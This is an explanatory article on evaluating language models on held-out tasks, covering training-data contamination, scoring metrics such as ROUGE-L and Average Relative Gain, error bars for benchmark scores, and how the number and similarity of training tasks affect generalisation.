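- **Reading the fine-tuning data.** The data for Vicuna, a chat model built on LLaMA, contained 33 entailment examples, and Vicuna scored 10.6 points above LLaMA on RTE. But the largest gain of another LLaMA-based model, Alpaca, was 24.2 points on a dataset for which they found no examples, so exposure is clearly not the only cause of such gains.
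- **Asking the model for examples.** Most GPT-3 versions could write examples of the older tasks. This method missed examples that were definitely in Alpaca's data. It could also raise false alarms, because a capable model may be able to invent an example from a description alone, as GPT-3 did with whole tasks for MineDojo.
- **Checking for exact reproduction.** In Spider, models turn questions into database queries. If the prompt leaves out the names of the tables and the model still gets them exactly right, it has very likely seen them before. Models with more exact reproductions also had higher accuracy (R = 0.88).

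Even the last result doesn't show how much exposure raised the scores, as Li and Flanigan acknowledge. A better model might do better on both measures. And when these methods find no sign of exposure, the pre-training data may still have included the task.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues assume that nobody can reliably detect or prevent training on the test task. To correct for it, they fine-tune every model on the same task data before comparing them.

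Researchers tested 56 base models, pre-trained with no declared fine-tuning, on MMLU and GSM-8K. They split the models into older and newer groups at November 2023, around when developers began to report adding instructions with answers to their pre-training data, or choosing the data partly by its effect on benchmark scores.

Newer models might also do better because they are bigger or trained for longer. To allow for that, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fitted this equation to the scores:

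A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

Here A is accuracy and r is the accuracy from guessing. C is pre-training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Below the threshold c_e, a model does no better than guessing, and above it, accuracy rises at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is random noise. The quantity of interest is θ, the difference in accuracy between newer models and older ones trained with the same compute.

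For MMLU, the practice data consisted of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM-8K, it was about 600,000 maths problems. The table gives the lead in percentage points:

| Comparison | MMLU | GSM-8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones, as released | 7.3 | 19.1 |
| The same, after equal practice | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over older models without | 8.6 | 22.3 |
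| The same, after further practice for both groups | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The newer models' lead almost disappeared. To check the method, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues deliberately created a similar lead by giving some of the older models practice, then removed it in the same way (last two rows).

They also tested whether newer models had memorised the answers or learned the format. ARC and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model doesn't see the options and researchers check which answer it rates as the most probable continuation. In that format, newer models led by only 0.1 points on ARC and 1.2 on HellaSwag. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, as MMLU does, the lead grew to 12.0 and 11.4 points. Switching MMLU to the cloze format cut the lead there to 0.8 points.

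Memorised answers would probably have helped in both formats. The newer models seem to have been better at multiple-choice questions, without necessarily knowing more. A search for test questions in the training data would have missed this third kind of exposure.

The extra practice changes which models look best. Before it, the Qwen 1.5 models beat Llama 2, and the older Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, all three families followed much the same trend. The apparent progress since November 2023, measured by accuracy for a given amount of computation, shrank to about a sixth of its original size. These were base models from 2024 or earlier, so the result doesn't measure progress since then.

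Practice also affects how large a model must be before it shows any ability. Older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pre-training. After 64,000 practice examples, the threshold was 5.6 × 10²⁰, about 23 times lower. A small model that fails a held-out task completely may therefore have learned a good deal about the subject and lack only practice with the format.

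### What equal practice gives up

After this treatment, the test task is no longer held out. The score measures how well a model does after 100,000 practice questions, which helps someone choosing a model to fine-tune. The shop, with its 5,000 labelled complaints, is roughly in that position.

For summaries, the shop has no labelled examples and wants a model that works straight away. A newer model's head start is a real advantage here, wherever it came from, and giving every model equal practice would hide it. Equal practice is also a problem for researchers who want to know whether a model can handle an unfamiliar kind of task, because it makes the task familiar to every model.

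The method also needs permission to fine-tune each model and plenty of practice data, which many tasks in a large pool don't have. Changing the test format instead requires no training. Testing MMLU in the cloze format removed nearly all of the newer models' lead, although this works only for questions with a fixed set of possible answers.

### When the training data is closed

The developers of closed models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check it for overlap with the held-out tasks. Li and Flanigan therefore advise against using closed models as baselines in zero-shot and few-shot comparisons. Publishing a model's weights is not enough to allow this check. LLaMA's developers named their sources but didn't release the processed text, and web pages can change after a developer copies them. A plain text search can also miss a dataset stored in a different file format.

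Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control benchmark from the same field next to the main one. If a model improves on the main benchmark but not on the control, it has probably learned something narrow. For instance, training on rewritten mysteries raised the MuSR score, but the score on True Detective, another set of mysteries, stayed between 28% and 30%. True Detective is not an ideal control, because the score was low throughout, and Spiesberger and colleagues advise choosing a control on which the model does well above chance.

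Exposure to a test during training can also raise a model's score on the control benchmark, so a gain on both doesn't rule out exposure. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises raised the score on unseen MBPP problems from 46.4% to 53.6%. The score on HumanEval, the control, rose more, from 55.3% to 67.0%.

Fairly small amounts of exposure can raise scores. In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with rewritten mysteries. They based this proportion on the rate of rewritten MBPP problems they had found near the test items in Olmo 3's data. The model's scores on mysteries it had not met in any form rose by 13 to 19 points.

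Another approach is to estimate how familiar each test item is to the model. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, had a language model rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks on 18 scales. One scale, "atypicality", runs from common to unique and is meant to account for contamination and for similar material in training. A famous riddle would presumably get a lower rating than a newly written one. The ratings can also be used for closed models, but they are informed guesses about what the training data contains.

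Robot benchmarks have the same problem. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests models that control a simulated robot arm. It takes 40 tabletop tasks from an older benchmark, LIBERO, and draws 8 of them at random for evaluation. The paper warns that the pre-trained models may still have met those 8 tasks before. At least one of the 17 models tested had already been fine-tuned on all four of LIBERO's original task suites.

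The paper's own training experiment shows how held-out tasks can enter the training data. The researchers fine-tuned one model on demonstrations with disturbances, such as a moved object or an obstacle in the arm's path, and kept the 8 evaluation tasks out of that set. To preserve the model's existing skills, they also added 20 ordinary demonstrations of each of the 40 original tasks, including those 8. As a result, 160 training demonstrations, a tenth of the total, showed the evaluation tasks. The model then scored 70.1% on what the paper calls "unseen tasks", but it had already trained on those tasks without disturbances and on other tasks with disturbances, so only the combination was new.

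### Is exposure a problem at all?

One could reply that broad exposure is the purpose of pre-training. A shop that hires an assistant doesn't mind if the person has written summaries before. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make a similar point with the 1968 Olympics, held in Mexico City at an altitude of 2,340 metres. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared, and the organisers responded by letting everyone train that way.

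The reply is convincing if the aim is to get a familiar task done, but it doesn't establish that a held-out score shows an ability to do *new* kinds of task. Some of the shop's future tasks will involve rules and software that don't exist yet, so it would help to know how well a model performs as tasks become less like those in its training data.

LIBERO-Pro2.0 tests a related problem by changing the conditions around tasks that are often familiar. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, succeeded in 97.1% of ordinary trials and 94.6% of trials with reworded instructions. Its average across 22 kinds of change, most of them to the scene, the camera or the robot, was 58.9%. All 17 models averaged between 25 and 42 percentage points lower under these changes than in ordinary trials. In some trials, the arm made the motions of grasping an object that the researchers had removed.

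How widely practice transfers also depends on what the model learned from it. Practice with multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks eliminated the newer models' lead on ARC and HellaSwag as well as on MMLU, so skill with the format seems to transfer widely. Practice on MuSR mysteries helped with other MuSR mysteries but hardly at all with True Detective. Researchers can check roughly how close a test task is to the training data of an open model such as Olmo 3. They can't check this for a closed model, though they can change the task and measure how much the score drops.

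## How are scores on different tasks combined and compared?

A benchmark with 119 held-out tasks produces 119 scores for every model, and researchers usually want a single number for comparing models. Combining the scores is difficult because the tasks need different scoring rules and the average depends on which tasks are in the test.

### Scores on different scales

Ye and colleagues used seven scoring rules for the tasks in CrossFit. One is accuracy, the share of answers that are right. Another is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's alarms that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that it finds):

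F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Others include ROUGE-L, the measure of word overlap, and two correlation coefficients, which can be negative.

Suppose that 5 of the shop's 100 test emails are complaints:

| Model | Complaints found | False alarms | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never reports a complaint | 0 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| Reports eight | 4 | 4 | 95% | 62% |

The two models have the same accuracy, but only the second is useful to the shop. If the designers average this task's score with others, the result depends on which scoring rule they chose for it. The same number can also mean different things on different tasks. Random guessing gets about 50% accuracy on a balanced yes/no task, but a ROUGE-L score of 50 would be good for a summary.

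Counting wins is one way to compare models across tasks without putting the scores on a common scale. T0's developers report that it matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. However, this kind of count treats a lead of half a point the same as a lead of 20 points. The 11 datasets also cover only four tasks, so the wins are not independent.

### Average Relative Gain

Ye and colleagues instead convert every result into a percentage change. They first fine-tune a model directly on the few examples of an unseen task. They then repeat this with a model that has already trained on the seen tasks. Average Relative Gain (ARG) is the mean change across T unseen tasks:

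ARG = (1/T) · Σ (after − before) / before

In the paper's example, F1 on one task rises from 50% to 70%, a relative gain of 40%, and accuracy on another falls from 40% to 30%, a relative loss of 25%. The ARG is the average of the two changes, (40 − 25) / 2 = 7.5%.

A task with a very low starting score can dominate this average. If nine tasks fall from 50 to 45 and a tenth rises from 2 to 6, the relative changes are nine losses of 10% and one gain of 200%. The ARG is +11%, although the plain average fell by 4.1 points. With 100 test instances, the rise from 2 to 6 is only four more correct answers, which could easily be luck.

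The formula is also undefined when a task's starting score is zero, and it counts a correlation's improvement from −0.1 to 0.2 as a loss of 300%. A rise from 90 to 99 and a rise from 10 to 11 both count as 10%. The normalised gain in SkillsBench, which divides the rise by the room left for improvement, would be 90% for the first and about 1% for the second.

Ye and colleagues use ARG only for a high-level comparison and also report each task separately. The separate scores matter because about 13% of their results were more than 5% worse after the extra training, even though every method they tried had a positive ARG.

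### One metric for every task

Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of mixed scales by scoring every task in Super-NaturalInstructions with ROUGE-L. In its usual form, ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both the model's output and the reference answer, allowing gaps. It then computes precision and recall from the length of that series and combines them as F1 does.

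Suppose the correct summary of an email is "The customer wants a refund for a broken kettle", which has nine words. If a model writes "Customer wants refund, kettle broken", all five of its words are in the correct summary, but only four count as being in the right order because "kettle" and "broken" are swapped. Its precision is 4/5, its recall is 4/9 and its score is 57. A model that writes "The customer wants a refund for a working kettle" scores 89, although it gets the main fact wrong. For one-word answers, the score is either 100 or 0, so it behaves like accuracy.

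To check ROUGE-L, Wang and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each model's answers were at least as good as the reference answers. Across the systems they compared, the ratings and the ROUGE-L scores had a correlation of 0.998. This is strong evidence that ROUGE-L can rank systems of very different quality, but weaker evidence that it can rank systems that are similar in quality or compare systems on a single task.

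Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the metric works badly for rewriting and error correction, because a model can score highly by copying the input. If the task is to correct "He go to the shop yesterday", a model that changes nothing gets five of the six words right and scores 83.

Scores also depend on how researchers obtain a model's answer. T0's developers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer option and counted the most probable one as its answer. Wang and colleagues had models write out their answers. A model that writes "Yes, it follows" when the expected label is "1" gets no credit under Wang and colleagues' method, but might have been right under T0's.

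Many newer evaluations use a language model to judge open-ended answers. This avoids the problems of word matching but introduces a different source of error. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports that judges can change their verdicts between identical runs, even at settings meant to prevent this. Of 15 expected rankings between pairs of models, 12 held in every run of the main judge, but only 8 held with every judge.

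### A floor and a ceiling

A score of 62 is hard to interpret without knowing what a very bad and a very good system would get. Wang and colleagues give several reference points for their 119 English test tasks, from 2022:

| System | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Copying the input | 14.2 |
| Copying the answer from a random example | 28.5 |
| T5, 11 billion parameters, no instruction tuning | 30.2 |
| GPT-3 | 45.0 |
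| InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct, the same T5 trained on the benchmark's seen tasks | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks themselves | 74.3 |

Instruction tuning raised T5's score from 30.2 to 62.0, which closed 72% of the gap to the score of a model trained on the test tasks. That model's score is only an estimate of the upper limit, because the model had up to 1,000 training instances per task and a stronger model could beat it without having seen any of them.

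InstructGPT shows why the floor matters. It scored 52.1 on the English tasks and 52.8 on the 35 tasks in other languages, which looks like equal performance. But copying the answer from a random example scores 50.3 on the tasks in other languages, and training on those tasks gives 94.0. We can put both results on one scale:

(score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

InstructGPT covers 52% of the distance in English and 6% in the other languages.

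### How much the wording matters

A model's score on a task can vary considerably with the prompt, so T0's developers tested the model with every prompt they had for each dataset. They reported the median score and the interquartile range, which is the spread of the middle half of the scores, rather than the best result.

They also tested GPT-3 with ten prompts on RTE, an entailment dataset where guessing gets about 50%. The prompt from the original GPT-3 paper scored 58.8%, lower than the 63.5% reported in that paper, although OpenAI had not disclosed whether the model was the same. The other nine prompts had a median score of 52.96%. A reader who saw only the published figure would think GPT-3 was much better at entailment than it was with most wordings.

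Super-NaturalInstructions has just one instruction for each task, so its users can't measure this spread without writing more instructions. Some of the luck of the wording averages out across 119 separately worded tasks. But a choice that affects all the tasks at once, such as the judge or the layout of the prompt, does not average out. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) uses simulations to show that error bars which ignore such choices become less reliable as the number of test items grows, because the bars shrink while the error from the shared choice stays the same.

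### How much the choice of tasks matters

Suppose that the held-out tasks are a random sample of all the tasks we care about. The score on one instance is then

s = μ + a + e

where μ is the model's average over all such tasks. The term a is how far this task's average lies from μ, and e is how far this instance lies from the task's average. Let σ_b be the standard deviation of a (between tasks) and σ_w the standard deviation of e (within a task).

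Averaging n instances of one task divides the variance of e by n. It does nothing to a, because all n instances share it. The variance of one task's score is therefore σ_b² + σ_w²/n, and averaging over T independent tasks divides this by T:

Var(mean) = σ_b²/T + σ_w²/(Tn)

The square root of this is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and μ. Take σ_b = 25 points and σ_w = 50, which is the standard deviation of right-or-wrong answers when half are right. With 2 tasks of 100 instances each, the standard error is √(625/2 + 2,500/200), or about 18 points. With 119 tasks, it is about 2.3. Changing the number of instances makes much less difference:

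| Tasks | 10 instances each | 100 instances each | 10,000 instances each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 17.7 |
| 12 | 8.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| 119 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

A test with 119 tasks and 1,190 instances is far more precise than one with 2 tasks and 20,000 instances. Wang and colleagues lost little precision by using at most 100 instances per task.

If we only care about these 119 tasks, the first term disappears and the standard error falls to about 0.5 points. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 by NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction for questions. "Benchmark accuracy" is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and "generalized accuracy" is performance on all similar questions, which needs wider error bars. People who use held-out tasks usually want to know about tasks in general, so they need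 the first term. The formula is still only a rough guide, because designers such as Wang and colleagues choose the held-out tasks by hand rather than at random.

### Tasks that rise and fall together

The formula also holds only if the tasks are independent. The held-out tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions come from only 12 categories, and results within a category are probably correlated, as they are for variants of one template. If the 119 English tasks were split equally among 12 categories, with a correlation of 0.3 between tasks in the same category, the standard error would rise from 2.3 to about 4.4.

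Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a correction called the clustered standard error:

SE²_clustered = SE² + (1/N²) · Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

Here N is the number of questions, s̄ is the average score, and s_ic is the score on question i in cluster c. The sum covers every pair of questions from the same cluster. If the two scores in a pair tend to be both above average or both below, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for clusters raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

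Drawing many problems from the same source makes a benchmark score less certain, by an amount that varies a lot between benchmarks. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) repeatedly drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which makes variants of school maths problems from templates. A small maths model's average score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across sets when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With 10 templates, ordinary 95% error bars contained the true score only 51% of the time.

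The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. The standard deviation was 7.1 points for 40 tasks drawn at random and 9.0 points for 40 tasks drawn from two projects, 20 from each. Tasks from the same project have much less in common than variants of one maths problem.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Much of the uncertainty comes from some tasks being harder than others, and two models usually find the same tasks hard. Researchers can therefore subtract one model's score from the other's on each task and then average the differences. The variance of the result is

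Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 · Cov(A, B)

where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive if the models tend to do well on the same tasks. Suppose that each average has a standard error of 2.3 points and that the correlation between the models' scores is 0.8. Treating the two results as unrelated gives the difference a standard error of 3.3 points, while the paired comparison gives 1.5. A lead of 4 points could easily be luck in the first case but probably not in the second.

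Pairing only works if researchers have both models' scores on each task or question, so benchmarks should publish these as well as the averages.

The same model can also give different answers to the same question. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that this variation is usually larger than the variation between questions that remains after pairing the two models' scores on each question. Averaging several answers per question therefore makes much smaller differences detectable. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models with scores near 50% need to differ by about 11 points for an ordinary comparison to be statistically significant. Pairing lowers this to 8 points, and pairing and averaging together lower it to 2 to 4.

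### Error bars for small benchmarks

The usual 95% error bar extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that these bars are usually too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred results. In its simulations with 100 questions, the 95% bars contained the true score 92.5% of the time.

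If a model gets all 20 questions right, the usual formula gives an error bar of zero width, as if its true accuracy were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from about 84% to 100%.

For held-out tasks, the number of *tasks* usually matters most, and it can be very small. T0's main test has four, so with the standard deviations used above, its average would have a standard error of about 13 points. Researchers also have to estimate the variation between tasks from the same few tasks, which adds uncertainty. With only two tasks, the multiplier for a 95% confidence interval rises from 1.96 to 12.7, which makes the interval too wide to be useful.

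More tasks would help, but a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run, according to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute also warns that simple statistical tests on averaged data are often inadequate for such evaluations. NIST recommends considering mixed models, which jointly estimate the variation between questions and within each question. These models can give narrower error bars but require more assumptions about the data.

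Qiu suggests estimating the variation from earlier results. On SWE-bench Verified, the results of three earlier systems predicted fairly well how much precision a typical new system's score would lose if its 40 test tasks came from only two projects. The prediction was less reliable for individual systems, because some systems' scores vary much more between projects than others.

Many published comparisons have no error bars or have misleading ones. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* cites a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which ran any statistical test. It also points out that AI companies often draw bars of one standard error, which are about half as wide as a 95% interval. If two models' bars barely miss overlapping, the models may look clearly different even though an unpaired test would find no significant difference.

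When a leaderboard compares many models, some gaps will look statistically significant by chance. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed one public comparison and found that, after correcting for this, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant.

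## How much does the choice of training tasks change the result?

If two teams fine-tune the same model and test it on the same held-out tasks but get different scores, with error bars that don't overlap, one team may have used more training tasks, or training tasks more similar to the test tasks. Researchers have usually found that training on more tasks improves held-out scores. The effect of similarity is much harder to measure, partly because researchers usually judge similarity by categories assigned by hand.

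### More tasks or more examples

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter T5 on random subsets of the training tasks in Super-NaturalInstructions, and each doubling of the number of tasks added about 2.3 points to the score on held-out tasks. If the pattern continued beyond 757 tasks, adding another 2.3 points would take 757 more tasks.

Training on more tasks can make up for using a smaller model. T5-large, which has about 770 million parameters, scored 48.0 after training on 757 tasks, nearly matching the 48.4 that the 3-billion-parameter version scored after training on 128.

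Adding more examples of the same tasks helped much less. Scores levelled off at 64 examples per task, although the average task in the pool has about 3,100. Wang and colleagues warn that further examples lengthen training and may make the model overfit to the training tasks. In CrossFit, Ye and colleagues similarly found that giving the model eight times as many examples of each training task improved the average gain on held-out paraphrase tasks by only 4%. A shop that wants its model to cope with new tasks would therefore probably do better with 64 emails for each of 20 tasks than with 1,280 emails for one task.

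Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026), in *RLVE*, tested the same idea with reinforcement learning. From their pool of 400 environments, they drew 50 at random to hold out, and made a fixed test of 50 problems from each. From the rest they built four training sets, each containing all the smaller ones:

- 1 environment: multiplication
- 4 environments: the same, plus division, sorting and a number game
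- 16 environments, including finding the shortest path through a network
- 256 environments

Four models were trained on each set, one with 7 billion parameters and three with 1.5 billion. One had only been pre-trained, one had learned from worked solutions, and two had already been through reinforcement learning. All four did better on the held-out environments with each larger set.

A shortage of problems can't explain why training on one environment worked less well than training on 256. The multiplication program can generate unlimited problems, and Zeng and colleagues had it move on to longer numbers whenever the model got 90% right.

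Another experiment used a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving on its original 136,000 training problems. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average on six outside benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. More training on the original problems raised the average by 0.49 points and used over three times as much computing time. The two kinds of training differed in other ways too, so this result is weaker evidence about the effect of the number of tasks than the comparison of the four training sets.

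For agents that operate a computer, *CUA-Gym* (2026) separates the number of environments from the amount of data. Reinforcement learning was too expensive for this comparison, so the researchers trained on successful runs by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Environments | Runs per environment | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 80 | 38 | 3,000 |
| 80 | 75 | 6,000 |

The first two rows differ only in variety, and the last two only in volume. More variety and more volume both helped on OSWorld-Verified, a set of everyday computer tasks, though the gain from variety alone was modest.

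### A larger pool also contains closer tasks

Zeng and colleagues describe their 50 held-out environments as out-of-distribution, and no training problem comes from any of them. But they drew the 50 at random, so some closely resemble training environments. Judging by its name, one held-out environment involves finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The 256 training environments include "MinimumSpanningTreeCounting", but none of the 16 in the next smaller training set has a spanning tree in its name. Similarly, "CountdownClose" is held out, and "CountdownEqual" is among the 256.

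Going from 16 environments to 256 therefore increases the number of tasks and also adds some that closely resemble the test, and either change could have raised the scores. The experiments with random subsets of Super-NaturalInstructions have a milder form of the same problem. Wang and colleagues removed whole categories from training, but a larger subset is still more likely to include the training task that is most useful for the test.

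To separate the two explanations, a researcher has to keep the number of training tasks constant and change only their type.

### CrossFit's eight partitions

In 2021, Ye and colleagues sorted CrossFit's 160 tasks by format and goal into four categories: classification, question answering, conditional generation (writing text, such as a summary, in response to an input) and others. Most categories have subcategories, such as inference and paraphrase within classification. They then made eight splits, which they call partitions.

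Their model was BART-Base, which has 139 million parameters. The table gives the Average Relative Gain from training on the seen tasks first:

| Training tasks | Test tasks | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 120 at random | 20 at random | 35.06% |
| 45 classification | 10 classification | 11.68% |
| 23 classification, 22 other | the same 10 | 11.82% |
| 45 non-classification | the same 10 | 11.91% |
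| 57 classification, none of them inference | 8 inference | 16.94% |
| 61 classification, none of them paraphrase | 4 paraphrase | 18.21% |
| 42 question answering, none of them reading comprehension | 9 reading comprehension | 32.81% |
| 29 question answering, none of them multiple-choice | 22 multiple-choice | 12.20% |

Only the second, third and fourth rows form a controlled comparison, because they use the same test and the same number of training tasks and differ only in how many of those tasks are classification. Their gains are within a quarter of a percentage point of each other, so training on 45 tasks unlike the test tasks helped about as much as training on 45 tasks like them.

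The figures above are for ordinary training on all the tasks together. Ye and colleagues also tried three forms of meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to a new task:

| Method | 45 classification | Mixture | 45 non-classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11.68% | 11.82% | 11.91% |
| MAML | 9.37% | 9.69% | 9.33% |
| First-order MAML | 10.28% | 13.75% | 11.20% |
| Reptile | 13.36% | 14.34% | 14.14% |

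Training only on classification did not give the best result with any of the four methods. Ye and colleagues were encouraged that a model could learn something useful from such different tasks, but they also concluded that their categories may not match how models learn transferable skills. In retrospect, they called their ontology, the scheme of categories behind the partitions, "flawed" because format and goal are only one aspect of task similarity.

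There were only ten test tasks, and the gains varied a lot from task to task, so near-equal averages don't rule out a real difference of a few points. The method may also have hidden the effect of format. Before each test, the model trained on 16 examples per class from the test task, which is enough to show it that the answer should be one of a few labels. A model that had already practised classification would then have less of an advantage than in a zero-shot test, where the model gets no such examples.

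### When extra training does harm

Across all the partitions and methods, 51.47% of the test results improved by more than 5%, 12.60% got worse by more than 5%, and the other 35.93% changed by less than that.

Two of the tasks that suffered were judging whether a sentence is acceptable English and splitting a web domain name into words. Ye and colleagues suspect that both resemble BART's pre-training, in which the model learned to restore damaged text. Training on other tasks may have overwritten part of that skill. If so, the gain depends on how close the test task is to both the pre-training and the training tasks, and a split based on categories ignores the pre-training.

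Some test tasks appear in two partitions, so their gains can be compared after different training:

| Test task | Training tasks | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) | 120 at random | 15.89% | 11.55% |
| | 57 classification, no inference | 10.88% | 10.94% |
| ARC (school science questions) | 120 at random | 1.30% | 4.22% |
| | 29 question answering, no multiple-choice | 6.49% | −6.22% |
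| RACE-High (high-school reading exams) | 120 at random | 26.71% | 6.59% |
| | 29 question answering, no multiple-choice | 7.27% | −6.28% |
| Quoref (questions about who or what a passage refers to) | 120 at random | 25.47% | 3.99% |
| | 42 question answering, no reading comprehension | 12.25% | 4.64% |

With ordinary training, three of the four gained more from the random partition. For RACE-High, the gain was more than three times as large. This is the expected result if related tasks help, because the random partition left other tasks of the same subcategory in training. But it also had two to four times as many training tasks, which could explain the difference too.

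The ARC results don't fit either explanation. Performance on ARC improved more after ordinary training on the smaller, supposedly more distant set, but meta-learning on that same set made it worse. Ye and colleagues found no consistent pattern in which training tasks help with which test tasks.

### Training on software help pages

A year later, *Few-shot Adaptation Works with UnpredicTable Data* (2022) reported even stranger results. The researchers turned tables from 23,744 websites into 413,299 small tasks. For example, one table on Google's support site pairs what a user may want to do, such as "report spam", with the right action, "submit a spam report". The model sees several complete rows and fills in the missing cell of another row. Any column can be the missing one, so a three-column table can give three tasks.

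They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large with MetaICL, the method that trains on demonstrations, and compared 5,000 of the table tasks with the curated language datasets that Min and colleagues had used. All the scores are average accuracies with demonstrations:

| Training | Classification | Question answering | Inference | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 40.2 | 34.0 | 33.7 |
| Curated datasets from other categories | 38.2 | 38.7 | 49.0 | 33.1 |
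| Curated datasets from the same category | 43.4 | 45.9 | not tested | not tested |
| 5,000 web-table tasks | 46.1 | 42.3 | 36.3 | 45.7 |

The first two columns are a reason not to generalize too far from CrossFit. Training on the same category beat training on other categories by 5.2 points for classification and 7.2 points for question answering. In MetaICL the model is given demonstrations of the test task but does not train on them, so practice with the format may matter more than it did in CrossFit. When Min and colleagues tested ordinary training without demonstrations, the category made almost no difference to classification. Whether similar tasks help seems to depend on the training method and on what the model is given at test time.

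The last row is harder to explain by similarity. Training a model to fill in cells from web tables raised its paraphrase score by 12 points, while training on curated datasets from other categories slightly lowered it. For inference, the curated datasets were far better than the web tables.

The researchers also trained models on narrow sets of tasks: 20 sets from single websites, 30 clusters of tasks with similar content, and 20 single language datasets. The best of these, Google's support site, raised performance on 52 test tasks by 7.5% on average, compared with 6.7% for a mixture of 40 curated datasets. None of the test tasks was about software. Two sites full of video-game trivia did about as well as the 5,000 mixed table tasks, while Wikipedia and two sites with good question-and-answer pairs gave below-average gains.

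The best of 70 candidates probably won partly by luck, even though the researchers ran each experiment three times. Its lead of 0.8 points is therefore poor evidence that software help pages are better than curated datasets. The stronger finding is that such a narrow and unrelated set performed about as well.

People were also bad at guessing which tasks would help. The researchers sorted 2,000 tasks by quality, giving the top rating to those that tested useful abilities and that a person could answer. They trained one model on 200 high-quality tasks and another on 200 low-quality ones, many of which were junk or lacked essential context. The two models' results differed by less than 1%, and training on the high-quality tasks worked no better than training on randomly chosen ones.

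Raising the number of tasks above 40 did not improve scores either, and beyond 5,000 tasks the scores fell. This contradicts the steady rise in Super-NaturalInstructions, but the two pools of tasks are very different. Every web-table task involves filling in a missing cell, so a model may learn little more from a thousand tables than from forty, whereas a new task in Super-NaturalInstructions can add a new kind of instruction. The number of training tasks therefore doesn't determine how varied they are, and the same is true of test tasks.

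The researchers think their models mostly learned how to use demonstrations, and that almost any set of tasks in the right form can teach this. That would explain why narrow training produced broad gains, but not why some narrow sets worked so much better than others. The researchers found no clear pattern in those differences.

### Distance between descriptions

If categories and human guesses are unreliable, researchers can try to calculate how far apart two tasks are. The easiest way is to compare their descriptions. A program turns each description into an embedding, as in the search for leaked test questions, and measures the angle between the two.

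Yu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *CrossEnv*, used this method on agents. They trained Qwen3 models on tasks that involve several simulated services, such as booking a restaurant to suit a flight's arrival time, and tested them on four outside benchmarks. For each test instruction x, they found the most similar training instruction z:

s(x) = max over z of f(x) · f(z) / (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(z)‖)

Here f is the embedding, and s is 1 if the closest training instruction's embedding points in exactly the same direction. They divided each benchmark into four groups, from least to most similar, and compared the trained models with the original ones.

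The 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models both improved on average in the least similar group of every benchmark. They did not consistently improve more in the more similar groups, so similar wording was a poor predictor of how much the training would help on these benchmarks.

One reason may be that an instruction leaves out much of what makes a task easy or hard. "Refund this customer" could refer to a form with one button or to a system with six screens and a strict returns policy, and its embedding would be the same in both cases. Yu and colleagues point out that a low similarity score does not show that an environment or subject is new. The test instructions came from outside benchmarks, so they may also all have been fairly unlike the training ones, and such a narrow range of similarity would make any trend hard to see.

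Yu and colleagues had better luck with a measure based on what the agent had practised. They made 150 tasks from pairs of services that had appeared together in training, and another 150 from pairs that had not, although the model had used each service before. The table shows how much training raised the success rate, in percentage points:

| Model size | Pairs seen in training | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
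| 1.7 billion | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 4 billion | 30.0 | 24.0 |
| 8 billion | 28.0 | 16.0 |

All three models gained less on new pairs of services. The difference was only two tasks out of 150 for the smallest model, but 18 for the largest. The two groups contain different tasks, so differences in difficulty could explain some of the gap. Still, whether services had occurred together was associated with a difference in the expected direction at every model size, whereas the wording of the instructions was not.

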